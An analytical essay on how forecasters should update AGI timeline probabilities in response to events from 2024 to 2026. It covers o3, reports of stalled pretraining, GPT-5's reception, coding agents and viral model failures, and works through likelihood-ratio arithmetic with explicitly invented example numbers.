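The rapid improvement from o1 to o3 might also have been temporary. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the two announcements were only three months apart, whereas pretraining had produced a new model every one or two years. thezvi estimated the real gap at four to five months, because OpenAI had tested o1 for safety before announcing it but had not yet done so for o3. Much of the improvement also came from spending over $1,000 on a task, and a company can't multiply that spending many more times.

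Training costs were a similar limit. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a model comparable to o1, cost only about $1 million, while companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. A budget that small is easy to increase tenfold, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that OpenAI did this between o1 and o3. If tenfold increases continued every few months, reasoning training would use as much computation as the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training as a whole.

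Ord was more pessimistic in November 2025. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation at answer time, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. In his view, one increase of that size had cost companies little because they started from so little reinforcement learning, but they could not afford another. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from increasing reinforcement learning.

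Even a gain that never repeats brings AGI somewhat closer. At fourfold growth a year, a gain equivalent to ten times the computation saves

$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 4} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and about three percentage points for each year after that. Moving the whole timeline 1.7 years earlier raises the 30% to 35%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. That figure is probably too high, because a sensible forecast in 2023 would already have allowed for some new techniques. A much higher ratio would require evidence that the new method had made progress permanently faster.

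### What followed

The objection about cost has weakened the most. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle. o3's cheaper run had cost an estimated 50 times as much per puzzle, and its more expensive run over 8,000 times as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored under 3% ten months earlier. A forecaster who reduced the likelihood ratio in December 2024 because of o3's price was reacting mostly to a temporary cost.

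Time horizons kept rising over the following year. On METR's revised suite, o3 had a 50% time horizon of 121 minutes. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. That is at least three doublings in the eleven months after o3's release, or at least one every four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, so its figures can't show whether the pace has slowed since then.

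Ord expected some further gains from reinforcement learning, so this growth doesn't refute him. Companies also improved pretraining and used more computation for each answer, so the horizons don't show how much of the growth came from the method behind o1. But the growth is evidence against the simplest version of the one-time rise, in which o3 already had most of the gains the method could produce.

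The objection about checkable tasks has held up better. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind went beyond numerical answers and reached gold-medal level on that year's math Olympiad problems with written proofs, but graders can mark proofs right or wrong too. In METR's November 2026 tests, models still did worse on tasks that called for judgment than on coding.

With hindsight, a forecaster could describe the development of 2024 as a new method followed by at least another year of rapid progress. If the likelihood of that continued progress, once companies had found the method, was 70% under the short hypothesis and 50% under the long one, it would multiply the total by 1.4, from 1.6 to 2.2. A 30% probability of short timelines would then rise to 48% instead of 40%. But the evidence for the continued progress is the time horizons and benchmark scores that followed o3, so anyone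 who has already updated on those should leave the total at 1.6.

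## Reports of disappointing pretraining runs

In November 2024, while OpenAI was developing o1 into o3, several news organisations reported that the largest pretraining runs at the leading companies had improved models less than the companies had hoped. Many forecasts of early AGI assumed that pretraining, the method that had produced GPT-4, would keep working, so some readers took the reports as strong evidence for longer timelines.

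### Leaks and measurements

Palazzolo published the first report, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, on the technology news site The Information. It concerned Orion, which OpenAI intended as the successor to GPT-4. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (2024), the claims came from OpenAI employees who had used and tested Orion. They thought it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion didn't consistently beat GPT-4 at programming. All of these claims came from unnamed people, and outsiders couldn't test the model.

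Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google, where a forthcoming version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and at Anthropic, where the schedule for the large model Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Anthropic had promised Opus "later this year" on its website and then removed the phrase, so outsiders could check part of that story, but not the reason for the delay.

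Reuters had a named source, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had left OpenAI six months earlier to start a rival company, so he knew the field well but also stood to benefit if people believed it needed a new approach.

Other insiders disagreed. Marketing AI Institute quotes an OpenAI employee who replied in public that the traditional scaling laws were "absolutely still a thing". In December the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well, and that Anthropic was using it privately to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge its answers. SemiAnalysis had no published measurements either, but Anthropic's prices make the claim plausible. The company charged $75 per million tokens (word fragments) written by its previous Opus model and $15 per million from Sonnet.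 Once Sonnet had most of the larger model's abilities, Anthropic had little reason to sell the larger one.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which let outsiders test it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, lists prices 15 times those of GPT-4o for input text and 10 times for output text, and calls the release "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". A defender of scaling pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as the original GPT-4 on a well-known coding benchmark. But some of that gain probably came from better training after pretraining, so the score can't settle whether scaling still works.

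OpenAI's team preferred to judge the GPT-4.5 run by its loss in predicting text. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the team thought that even small reductions in loss could greatly change a model's behaviour. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of GPT-4.5's loss with its other models' losses until November 2026.

Meta announced its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in April 2025 while still training it, and reported that it scored above GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release. Unnamed people told the newspaper that this was because Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

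### From report to fact

A forecaster using such reports has to estimate how strongly they indicate that the runs really disappointed, and how strongly a real disappointment would favour long timelines.

Leaks also appear when nothing is wrong with pretraining, because a large company runs many experiments, some fail, and an employee who worked on a failure may think the whole method is failing. Suppose reports like those of November 2024 had an 80% probability if large pretraining runs were generally disappointing and 30% if they weren't.

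"Disappointing" also covers two quite different situations, shown here with invented likelihoods.

| Large pretraining runs in late 2024 | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stopped falling as scaling laws predict | 5% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Loss fell as predicted, but the models weren't worth their cost | 25% | 35% | 0.7 |
| No general problem | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |

Together, the two kinds of disappointment have likelihoods of 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Someone who knew for certain that the runs had disappointed would therefore lower a 30% probability of short timelines to 20%. For someone who has only the reports, the ratio is

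$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

which lowers the 30% to 26%. The reports are fairly good evidence of a disappointment, since they raise its probability from 44% to 68%, but more than half of the effect on timelines is lost on the way.

More reports would not have changed the ratio much. If The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters had each found the story independently, the ratio would be 0.64 and the 30% would fall to 22%. Even a hundred independent reports could not push the ratio below 0.6, because they could only establish that the runs disappointed. The three reports weren't independent anyway. They appeared within days of one another, and reporters on the same subject often talk to the same people. The later news about Behemoth concerned a different company, but it could easily have reflected Meta's own engineering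 problems, so its ratio should be only slightly below 1.

### Whether bad news should undo the good

One forum writer argued in 2025 that people had barely changed their timelines in response to these reports, and that they should have. Good news about scaling had shortened their timelines for years, so the writer reasoned, by analogy with Newton's third law, that the failure of scaling should lengthen them by the same amount. The writer was working out what would follow if pretraining had stalled, without trying to prove that it had. The writer also allowed that forecasters needn't return fully to their earlier beliefs, because other ways of improving models had worked better than expected.

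The principle is wrong as stated. By conservation of expected evidence, the possible shifts balance only after the forecaster weights each by its probability. Suppose a forecaster at 30% thinks the next scaling result is 90% likely to be good, and that good news would raise the estimate to 32%. Bad news must then lower it to 12%, because

$$0.9 \times 32\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 30\%$$

The fall is 18 points and the rise is 2. The two would be equal only if good and bad news were equally likely.

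This makes the writer's complaint stronger for some people and weaker for others. In the earlier GPT-4 example, the forecaster who already trusted scaling laws gained one percentage point when the model met expectations and would have lost 24 if it hadn't. Such a person should react far more to a clear failure than they did to any success. Someone who always doubted scaling expected the failure and has less to revise.

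A disappointing run in 2024 is also different evidence from what a failure of GPT-4 in 2023 would have been, because scaling still worked as far as GPT-4. The forecaster should therefore start from their late-2024 belief and ask how probable the new result was under each hypothesis, instead of subtracting what the old results had added.

### How much GPT-4.5 tested

Defenders of short timelines replied that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to test what companies could do with the computing power they planned to buy. One of them estimated how many arithmetic operations per second the largest training systems perform.

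| Year | Training system | Speed | Multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 2024 (GPT-4.5) | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | 14 |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips of the GB200 generation | 10²¹ | 140 |
| 2028 to 2030 | a system drawing 5 gigawatts | 1.2 to 2.5 × 10²² | 1,700 to 3,500 |

The figures agree with the number and speed of the chips, but they don't show that GPT-4.5 was a small step from GPT-4. Scaling laws concern proportional increases, so it's fairer to compare steps in doublings. The factor of 14 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 is 3.8 doublings, about a third of the 10.7 to 11.8 doublings on the whole path from 2022 to 2028 or 2030.

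The argument works better against the way people judged GPT-4.5 in practice. They compared it with the newest models of early 2025, some of which plausibly used systems only about three times slower. A threefold increase is about 1.6 doublings, so a mediocre result from it is weak evidence about a further increase of 120-fold or more. A good result would have been weak evidence too. GPT-4.5 also lacked the reasoning training that had made o1 and o3 so much better, so nobody knew what a reasoning model built on it could do.

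Orion's testers compared it with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was a harsh comparison for a related reason. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or about six doublings. If each doubling brings the same improvement, a 14-fold increase should bring only a little over 60% of that jump. Even if Orion had been exactly on trend, it would have disappointed anyone who expected another jump of the same size.

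### Whether pretraining has to continue

For AGI to arrive early, pretraining may only need to produce a model good enough for other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to drive further progress, perhaps by automating AI research. On this view, a plateau matters a great deal before models reach that level and very little afterwards.

In the example above, bad news had a likelihood of 4% under the short hypothesis and 12.6% under the long one, a ratio of 0.32. This changes if, in half of the cases where the short hypothesis is true, existing models are already good enough for other methods to supply the remaining progress. Bad news about pretraining is then as likely in those cases as under the long hypothesis, so its likelihood under the short hypothesis rises to 8.3% and the ratio to 0.66. A forecaster who starts with a 30% probability for the short hypothesis would then drop to 22%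 instead of 12%.

One half may be generous, because the other methods could also have limits. A critic on the same forum pointed out that reinforcement learning can be unstable on complex tasks and may not improve as predictably as pretraining did. Redwood Research similarly warned in August 2025 that reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns when the underlying pretrained model stays the same, and noted that pretraining seemed to be delivering less than it used to.

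Redwood Research published a revised forecast at the same time, which gives a rough limit on how much this news moved one well-informed forecaster. The probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%, which implies likelihood ratios of 0.53 and 0.82. The main reason was that 2025 had not brought the very fast progress that had seemed possible, so the ratio for the pretraining news alone must have been closer to 1 than either figure.

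### Pretraining after GPT-4.5

OpenAI did not try to scale up GPT-4.5 that year. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A company would make this choice if pretraining had failed, but also if pretraining worked as well as ever and reinforcement learning had become a better use of the money, so the estimate is weak evidence about timelines. It also means that GPT-5 did not test pretraining beyond GPT-4.5's scale.

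The first signs of a recovery came from Google. In *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess*, Palazzolo attributed the quality of Gemini 3, released in November 2025, to improvements in pretraining, and described pretraining as an area where OpenAI had recently struggled. Google had been one of the companies in Bloomberg's report a year earlier, but its trouble was either temporary or limited to a particular model.

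Much better data came on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity. For every token in the sample, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

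$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and a recent model scored about 0.76 (47%).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate but takes about one at the later rate.

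Readers disagreed about what this data meant for the 2024 reports. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saw it as confirmation that pretraining had never stalled but had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other post-training.

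GPT-4.5 largely reconciles them. It was the exception in the years when loss was otherwise flat, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The bigger pretraining run did make a model that predicted text better, but for about three years OpenAI found better uses for most of its money. After GPT-4.5 it returned to models with a higher loss, presumably because they were cheaper to run.

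The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new method divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an unchanged model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, enough to hide a real improvement of 0.05. Toby Ord, who had been pessimistic about reinforcement learning, suspected that the whole shape of the graph was a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample is also small and consists only of code, so a company could lower this loss by training on more code without improving the model much at anything else.

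The graph shows loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it against training compute. If the loss fell faster in 2026 because OpenAI spent far more, the pace should slow when spending does, which is one of the main ways AGI could come late. Gains from better training methods would depend less on spending. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term investments in both research and computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI itself. He thinks AI could produce a rush of new pretraining ideas as early as 2027.

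Even a perfect record of the loss would not tell us when AGI will arrive. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, which would take about half a year to reach from 0.76 at the current rate. But he doesn't know what they will be, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels.

### The ratio in hindsight

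Later evidence mostly supports what Orion's testers said about the model, but the broader conclusion that pretraining had reached its limit has held up poorly. The best fit in the table of likelihoods is the row in which loss fell but the models weren't worth their cost. OpenAI's data can't confirm that loss fell as much as predicted, because the predicted fall depends on the compute used. A forecaster who had known this in November 2024 should have used that row's ratio of 0.7 and lowered their probability from 30% to 23%.

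By late 2026 the forecaster also knows that the lull ended. Suppose that, after such a disappointment, rapid improvement in pretraining within two years had a probability of 60% under the short hypothesis and 40% under the long one. The likelihoods of the whole episode are then 0.25 × 60% = 15% and 0.35 × 40% = 14%. The ratio is 1.07, which raises the probability of the short hypothesis from 30% to 31%. On these numbers, ignoring both the reports and the recovery would have made almost no difference to the forecast.

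Given those likelihoods, 0.82 was still the right ratio for the reports in 2024, because the forecaster had to allow for the possibility that the lull would last ten years. The 1.07 covers a longer development, which includes a recovery with a ratio of 1.5. A forecaster who now raises the ratio for the 2024 reports to 1.07, and then multiplies by 1.5 for the recovery, counts the recovery twice and arrives at 41%. Much of the 1.5 may already have been counted through the high scores and long time horizons of 2026, since better pretraining presumably contributed to them.

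It is fairer to use hindsight to judge forecasters on what they could have known at the time. In November 2024, a forecaster could already have worked out that a 14-fold increase in compute should bring a smaller improvement than a 70-fold increase, so treating a smaller improvement as proof of a plateau was an avoidable error. The 80% and 30% estimates for the leaks can also be tested, but only against a long list of companies and months, including those in which no such story appeared.

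## GPT-5 and its reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its test results were close to recent trends, but many people soon took the release as proof that AI had stalled. The model and the disappointed reaction to it are different developments, so a forecaster should give each its own likelihood ratio.

### What OpenAI released

GPT-5 combined several models in one product. A program called a router sent most questions to a fast model and the hard ones to a slower reasoning model. A reader of *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's analysis on Interconnects, matched the fast model to GPT-4o and the reasoning model to o3. Anyone whose question went to the fast model was therefore trying the replacement for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and could easily have missed what the reasoning model could do.

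The forum post *GPT-5 is out* lists two smaller versions of GPT-5 and a stronger one for subscribers who paid $200 a month. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI".

The launch went badly. Lambert complained of mislabelled charts, bugs in the live demonstrations and odd behaviour in the early rollout. These faults annoyed people but are not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

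GPT-5 ranked first in every category on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and first on a widely used composite of benchmarks. Its time horizon was the longest METR had measured, and in line with the trend. It cost about as much to use as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

### Why it was likely to disappoint

Earlier GPT models had set high expectations for GPT-5. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI (2025) points out that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on many topics, GPT-3 was the first to do many tasks without retraining, and GPT-4 was so good that competitors needed a year to catch up. He thought disappointment with GPT-5 was inevitable.

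Lee thinks OpenAI had already passed over two candidates for the name GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was the much larger model that people expected GPT-5 to be, but it performed too poorly to justify the name. The reasoning model o1 did bring a dramatic improvement, and Lee thinks OpenAI should have called it GPT-5. By early 2025 the company needed something to call GPT-5, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a simpler product. Altman had described this plan in February, when he announced that GPT-5 would be a system that included o3.

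OpenAI also had to afford to serve ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users. Lambert argues that GPT-5 could have met everyone's expectations only by being both AGI and cheap enough for the world's most popular AI product. A company with that many users has good reason to build a smaller model than the largest one it could build to impress forecasters.

Most of the progress since GPT-4 had also already reached the public in models with other names. On METR's original test suite, the 50% time horizon doubled 4.8 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The first 4.2 of those doublings had come by April, with o3, so GPT-5 added only 0.6, an eighth of the total. GPT-5 was a small step for people who compared it with o3, but it would have seemed a very large one to anyone who had last tried GPT-4.

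OpenAI tried to lower expectations. In July it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and added that it would not release a model that good "for many months". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models.

### "Plateau" and "on trend"

Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Lee found it the most capable model he had ever used, but he had seen no big jump in six months and suspected that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns.

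A commenter on *Notes and updates on GPT-5* made a more careful case for a plateau. Others had excused GPT-5 as a product release rather than a much larger model, and the commenter asked why OpenAI had not released a much larger one. The commenter thought the company had tried for two years, at enormous expense, and could not build a model much more capable than GPT-4. The commenter argued that the lack of a better candidate for the name GPT-5 therefore warranted a significant update.

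Lambert saw GPT-5 as on trend. He expected steady progress for the next 6 to 18 months, with no clear wall, but thought GPT-5 badly strained the arguments for an explosive takeoff. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, also denied that AI had hit a wall and added that there were many ways forward if it did.

Some people who doubted that AGI was near did not think AI progress had plateaued. Thane Ruthenis, replying to Zvi, called the rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He gave about a 20% probability to scenarios in which they transform the world or cause a catastrophe. He and Zvi could agree on all of GPT-5's scores and still disagree about what they implied for AGI.

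### Two likelihood ratios

The first ratio concerns measured ability. With invented likelihoods, a forecaster who knew about o3 might have written down this table in July 2025.

| GPT-5's measured ability | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the recent trend | 15% | 7% | 2.1 |
| Close to the trend | 65% | 63% | 1.03 |
| Far below the trend | 20% | 30% | 0.7 |

The actual result has a ratio of 1.03, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to 31%. The ratios calculated earlier from the growth in time horizon between o3 and GPT-5 were also close to 1.

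For the disappointment, the forecaster should ask how probable it was once GPT-5 had turned out to be on trend. The commenter's argument gives a way to do this. Suppose that, for an on-trend GPT-5, the probability that OpenAI was unable to build anything much better is 25% under the short hypothesis and 40% under the long one. If it was unable, GPT-5 had a 95% chance of disappointing people. If it was able but held back by cost or timing, the chance was still 80%, because of the name, the need for a cheap model and the many releases since GPT-4. The ratio is

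$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.75 \times 0.80}{0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.84}{0.86} \approx 0.97$$

This almost exactly cancels the 1.03, and the forecaster is back at 30%.

Someone who knew that OpenAI could not build a better model should use a ratio of 0.25/0.40, or 0.63, and lower their probability to 21%. The commenter in effect did this by treating the disappointment as proof that OpenAI could not. But the experimental mathematics model was evidence that OpenAI had something better in at least one field, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it was hardly the largest model the company could make.

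### Greenblatt's revision

Ryan Greenblatt gave the most carefully explained revision that month. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of 0.53. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 0.82.

The title of Greenblatt's post mentions GPT-5, and one reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, to undercut Anthropic's prices, or to avoid alarming the public. The last explanation would excuse any weak release, so it needs independent evidence. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year.

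His forecast from shortly before the release supports this. He predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about a quarter of a doubling lower and well within the measurement error.

The larger surprise was that 2025 as a whole had not been faster. At the start of the year, he had seen three ways in which it might be:

- Companies still spent little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly.
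- OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to train models for long software tasks, which would leave easy gains for whoever did.
- Some large pretraining runs might have failed for accidental reasons, and the next ones might succeed.

By July, two new Claude models had fallen somewhat short of what these arguments implied, and nothing from OpenAI was much better than o3 at software. He had begun to update before GPT-5 came out.

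Invented numbers can easily reproduce the size of his change. Suppose 2025 had a 55% chance of being very fast if full automation would come by the start of 2029, and a 15% chance otherwise. The likelihoods of an ordinary year are then 45% and 85%, a ratio of 0.53, which lowers the probability of full automation by that date from 25% to 15%. A very fast year would have raised it to 55%. On these numbers, a very fast year had a 25% chance, so the expected change was zero. Anyone who took a very fast 2025 seriously in January had to become less confident in full automation by the start of 2029 when it didn't happen.

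In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt also extrapolates from the trend. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but he thought o3 might have caused a one-time rise, and he expected them to double every 170 days from then on. At that rate, going from GPT-5's 25 minutes at 80% success to a working month of 167 hours would take about four years, or 8.6 doublings. He gave a probability of roughly 25% to reaching that level by the start of 2028, which would require doublings about every 96 days. Even then, he expected at least another year before AI could automate research engineering, and up to a year and a half more before it could automate the rest of AI research. A breakthrough could shorten all of this, and by August most of his scenarios with full automation before 2028 needed one.

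The same evidence partly supported the later date. Splitting his forecasts into three periods makes this visible.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Later figure divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The middle period gained slightly more than the last one, by a ratio of 1.2/1.1, or 1.09. Greenblatt attributes this to progress at or above the trend, which made it less likely that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. He thought this was a reasonable argument for raising his probability for 2033, but that the missing jump outweighed it. The single ratio of 0.82 for "by 2033" doesn't show that the two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions.

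### Coding agents and the reversal

The mood changed again within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) as "slop". Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers tried that December and found they could trust with whole projects.

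Rob Wiblin, the host, found no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had named, such as learning on the job. His explanation is that models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step, until delegating a task was quicker than doing it. Gradual improvement can have this effect, and users may feel that something entirely new has arrived. If a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step finishes 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 0.3% raises the completion rate to 74%.

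Greenblatt raised his forecast in early 2026. Redwood Research's April post puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, up from about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. This returned him almost exactly to his forecast from the start of 2025, which used the start of 2029 as its deadline, effectively the same date.

Opus 4.5 and a new OpenAI coding model had beaten his expectations. He would have given that little weight on its own, but their successors beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. In these projects, the AI can write its own tests and keep working until the software passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026.

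As evidence on the other side, he noted that judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and that poor judgment was the main obstacle when he tried to automate small safety research projects. He called his numbers unstable, and had moved toward longer timelines in the week before he published them.

That same month he described in advance what would change his mind again. Anthropic's staff had reported that its Mythos model made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically* shorten my timelines, as the full title runs, explains why he doubted this and what would follow if it were true. His rough formula for the resulting speed-up in AI progress is

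$$\frac{2}{3}X^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3}$$

Here X is how many times faster the staff would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. The formula assumes that two thirds of progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs. Greenblatt's best guess for X was 1.55, which gives a speed-up of 1.18, whereas an X of 4 gives about 1.75. If he came to believe the 4, he wrote, he would halve his median wait for "AI R&D parity" from five years to two and a half. (Parity is the point at which a company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020.)

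In November, METR's report on Anthropic estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Under Greenblatt's formula, X would have to be 5.3 for AI alone to cause a doubling. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a running collection of his comments, Greenblatt admits that he was "seriously wrong" to expect a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He calls the report a big update toward AI far beyond human ability within one to two years. By then he worked at METR, and he said he could not give his overall view because he might have confidential information. He had not seen the unredacted report.

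### Wiblin's badly timed episode

Wiblin describes an episode he recorded in January 2026 as perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) sets out to explain why forecasts had moved later during the second half of 2025. On Metaculus, the median date for a general AI system went from July 2031 to November 2033 in the course of that year. (In 2026 it moved earlier again.)

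The episode gives two main reasons. Training on mathematics and code mostly hadn't made models good at messier work, such as organising an event, as people had hoped. Wiblin also thought that over two thirds of the gains from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and that companies could not afford to let them think much longer still.

By July he had partly withdrawn the second reason. A Redwood Research analysis had found that AI's cost per successful task stayed at about 3% of a person's, even as tasks grew longer. Models were thinking longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks. The first reason still stood. An AI that ran a real café in Stockholm had spent most of its money in two months and ordered 120 eggs the café had no way to cook.

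His forecast changed less than his regret suggests. In January, he would have been shocked by full automation of AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July, he moved each of these dates about a year earlier but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He had also never believed that GPT-5 showed a plateau. In the January episode, he called that story "completely misguided" and placed GPT-5 in the middle of the faster trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

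### Were the updates mistakes?

Greenblatt's return to 26% doesn't prove that he should have stayed at 25%. A forecaster at 15% can coherently assign up to a 58% chance (15/26) to reaching 26% at some point. In August 2025, Greenblatt had good evidence against a year of very fast progress and could not have tried the models that came out in November.

Some of that evidence later turned out to be too pessimistic about AI progress. In January 2026, METR used a revised test suite and estimated a longer time horizon for GPT-5. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that the estimated pace of progress also rose, from a little over threefold a year to about tenfold. Forecasters who relied on the best published figures in August were not careless, but they could have allowed for more measurement error.

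Greenblatt might have avoided one error, which was badly underestimating how much longer AI's time horizon is on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. Models and tools for testing this already existed in 2025, although few people had built the software needed to keep an AI working on one project for long enough. His November error was harder to avoid, because the specific evidence that he wrote would have changed his mind was private, and outsiders couldn't have used it.

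There was also a good reason to keep some probability on a delayed jump. Before GPT-5 came out, one forecaster compared the situation with chatbots in a reply in Greenblatt's shortform. Someone in 2020 might have predicted that companies would soon turn language models into a mass product. By mid-2022 this had not happened, and some smart people wondered whether the models had hit a wall, but ChatGPT came out that November. The forecaster suggested that training models for long software tasks might likewise need a little more time, which is roughly what happened.

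People who concluded from GPT-5's launch that progress had stopped have a weaker defence. Lambert cited the benchmark results and METR's trend in his first reaction to the release, so the evidence against a plateau was public from the start. Wiblin's case is in between. When he recorded his January episode, Opus 4.5 had been out for about two months, and he mentioned that many people thought it was solving the problem of unreliable agents. He could reasonably have waited to see whether they were right, but a forecast made that month should have given their reports some weight.

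## Embarrassing failures

People who expect long timelines can point to striking events too, because models that win mathematics medals also fail at things a child can do. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this uneven profile of abilities "jagged".

The best-known failure is miscounting letters. For a long time, many chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two r's, because language models read tokens rather than individual letters. In 2025, Marcus used the example in *The latest AI scaling graph* to argue against a forecast that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks that take people over an hour. The failure had little to do with such tasks, and a model that can run a program can count letters with one line of code.

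### Why there is always another one

OpenAI's products alone have more than a billion weekly users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Many users look for mistakes on purpose, because a funny one gets attention. Suppose they find an average of 3 failures a month that are embarrassing enough to go viral if timelines are short, and 4.6 if timelines are long. If the failures turn up at random, the chance of at least one in a month is

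$$1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - e^{-4.6} \approx 0.99$$

The likelihood ratio for a viral failure is therefore 0.96, which lowers a 30% probability of short timelines to 29%.

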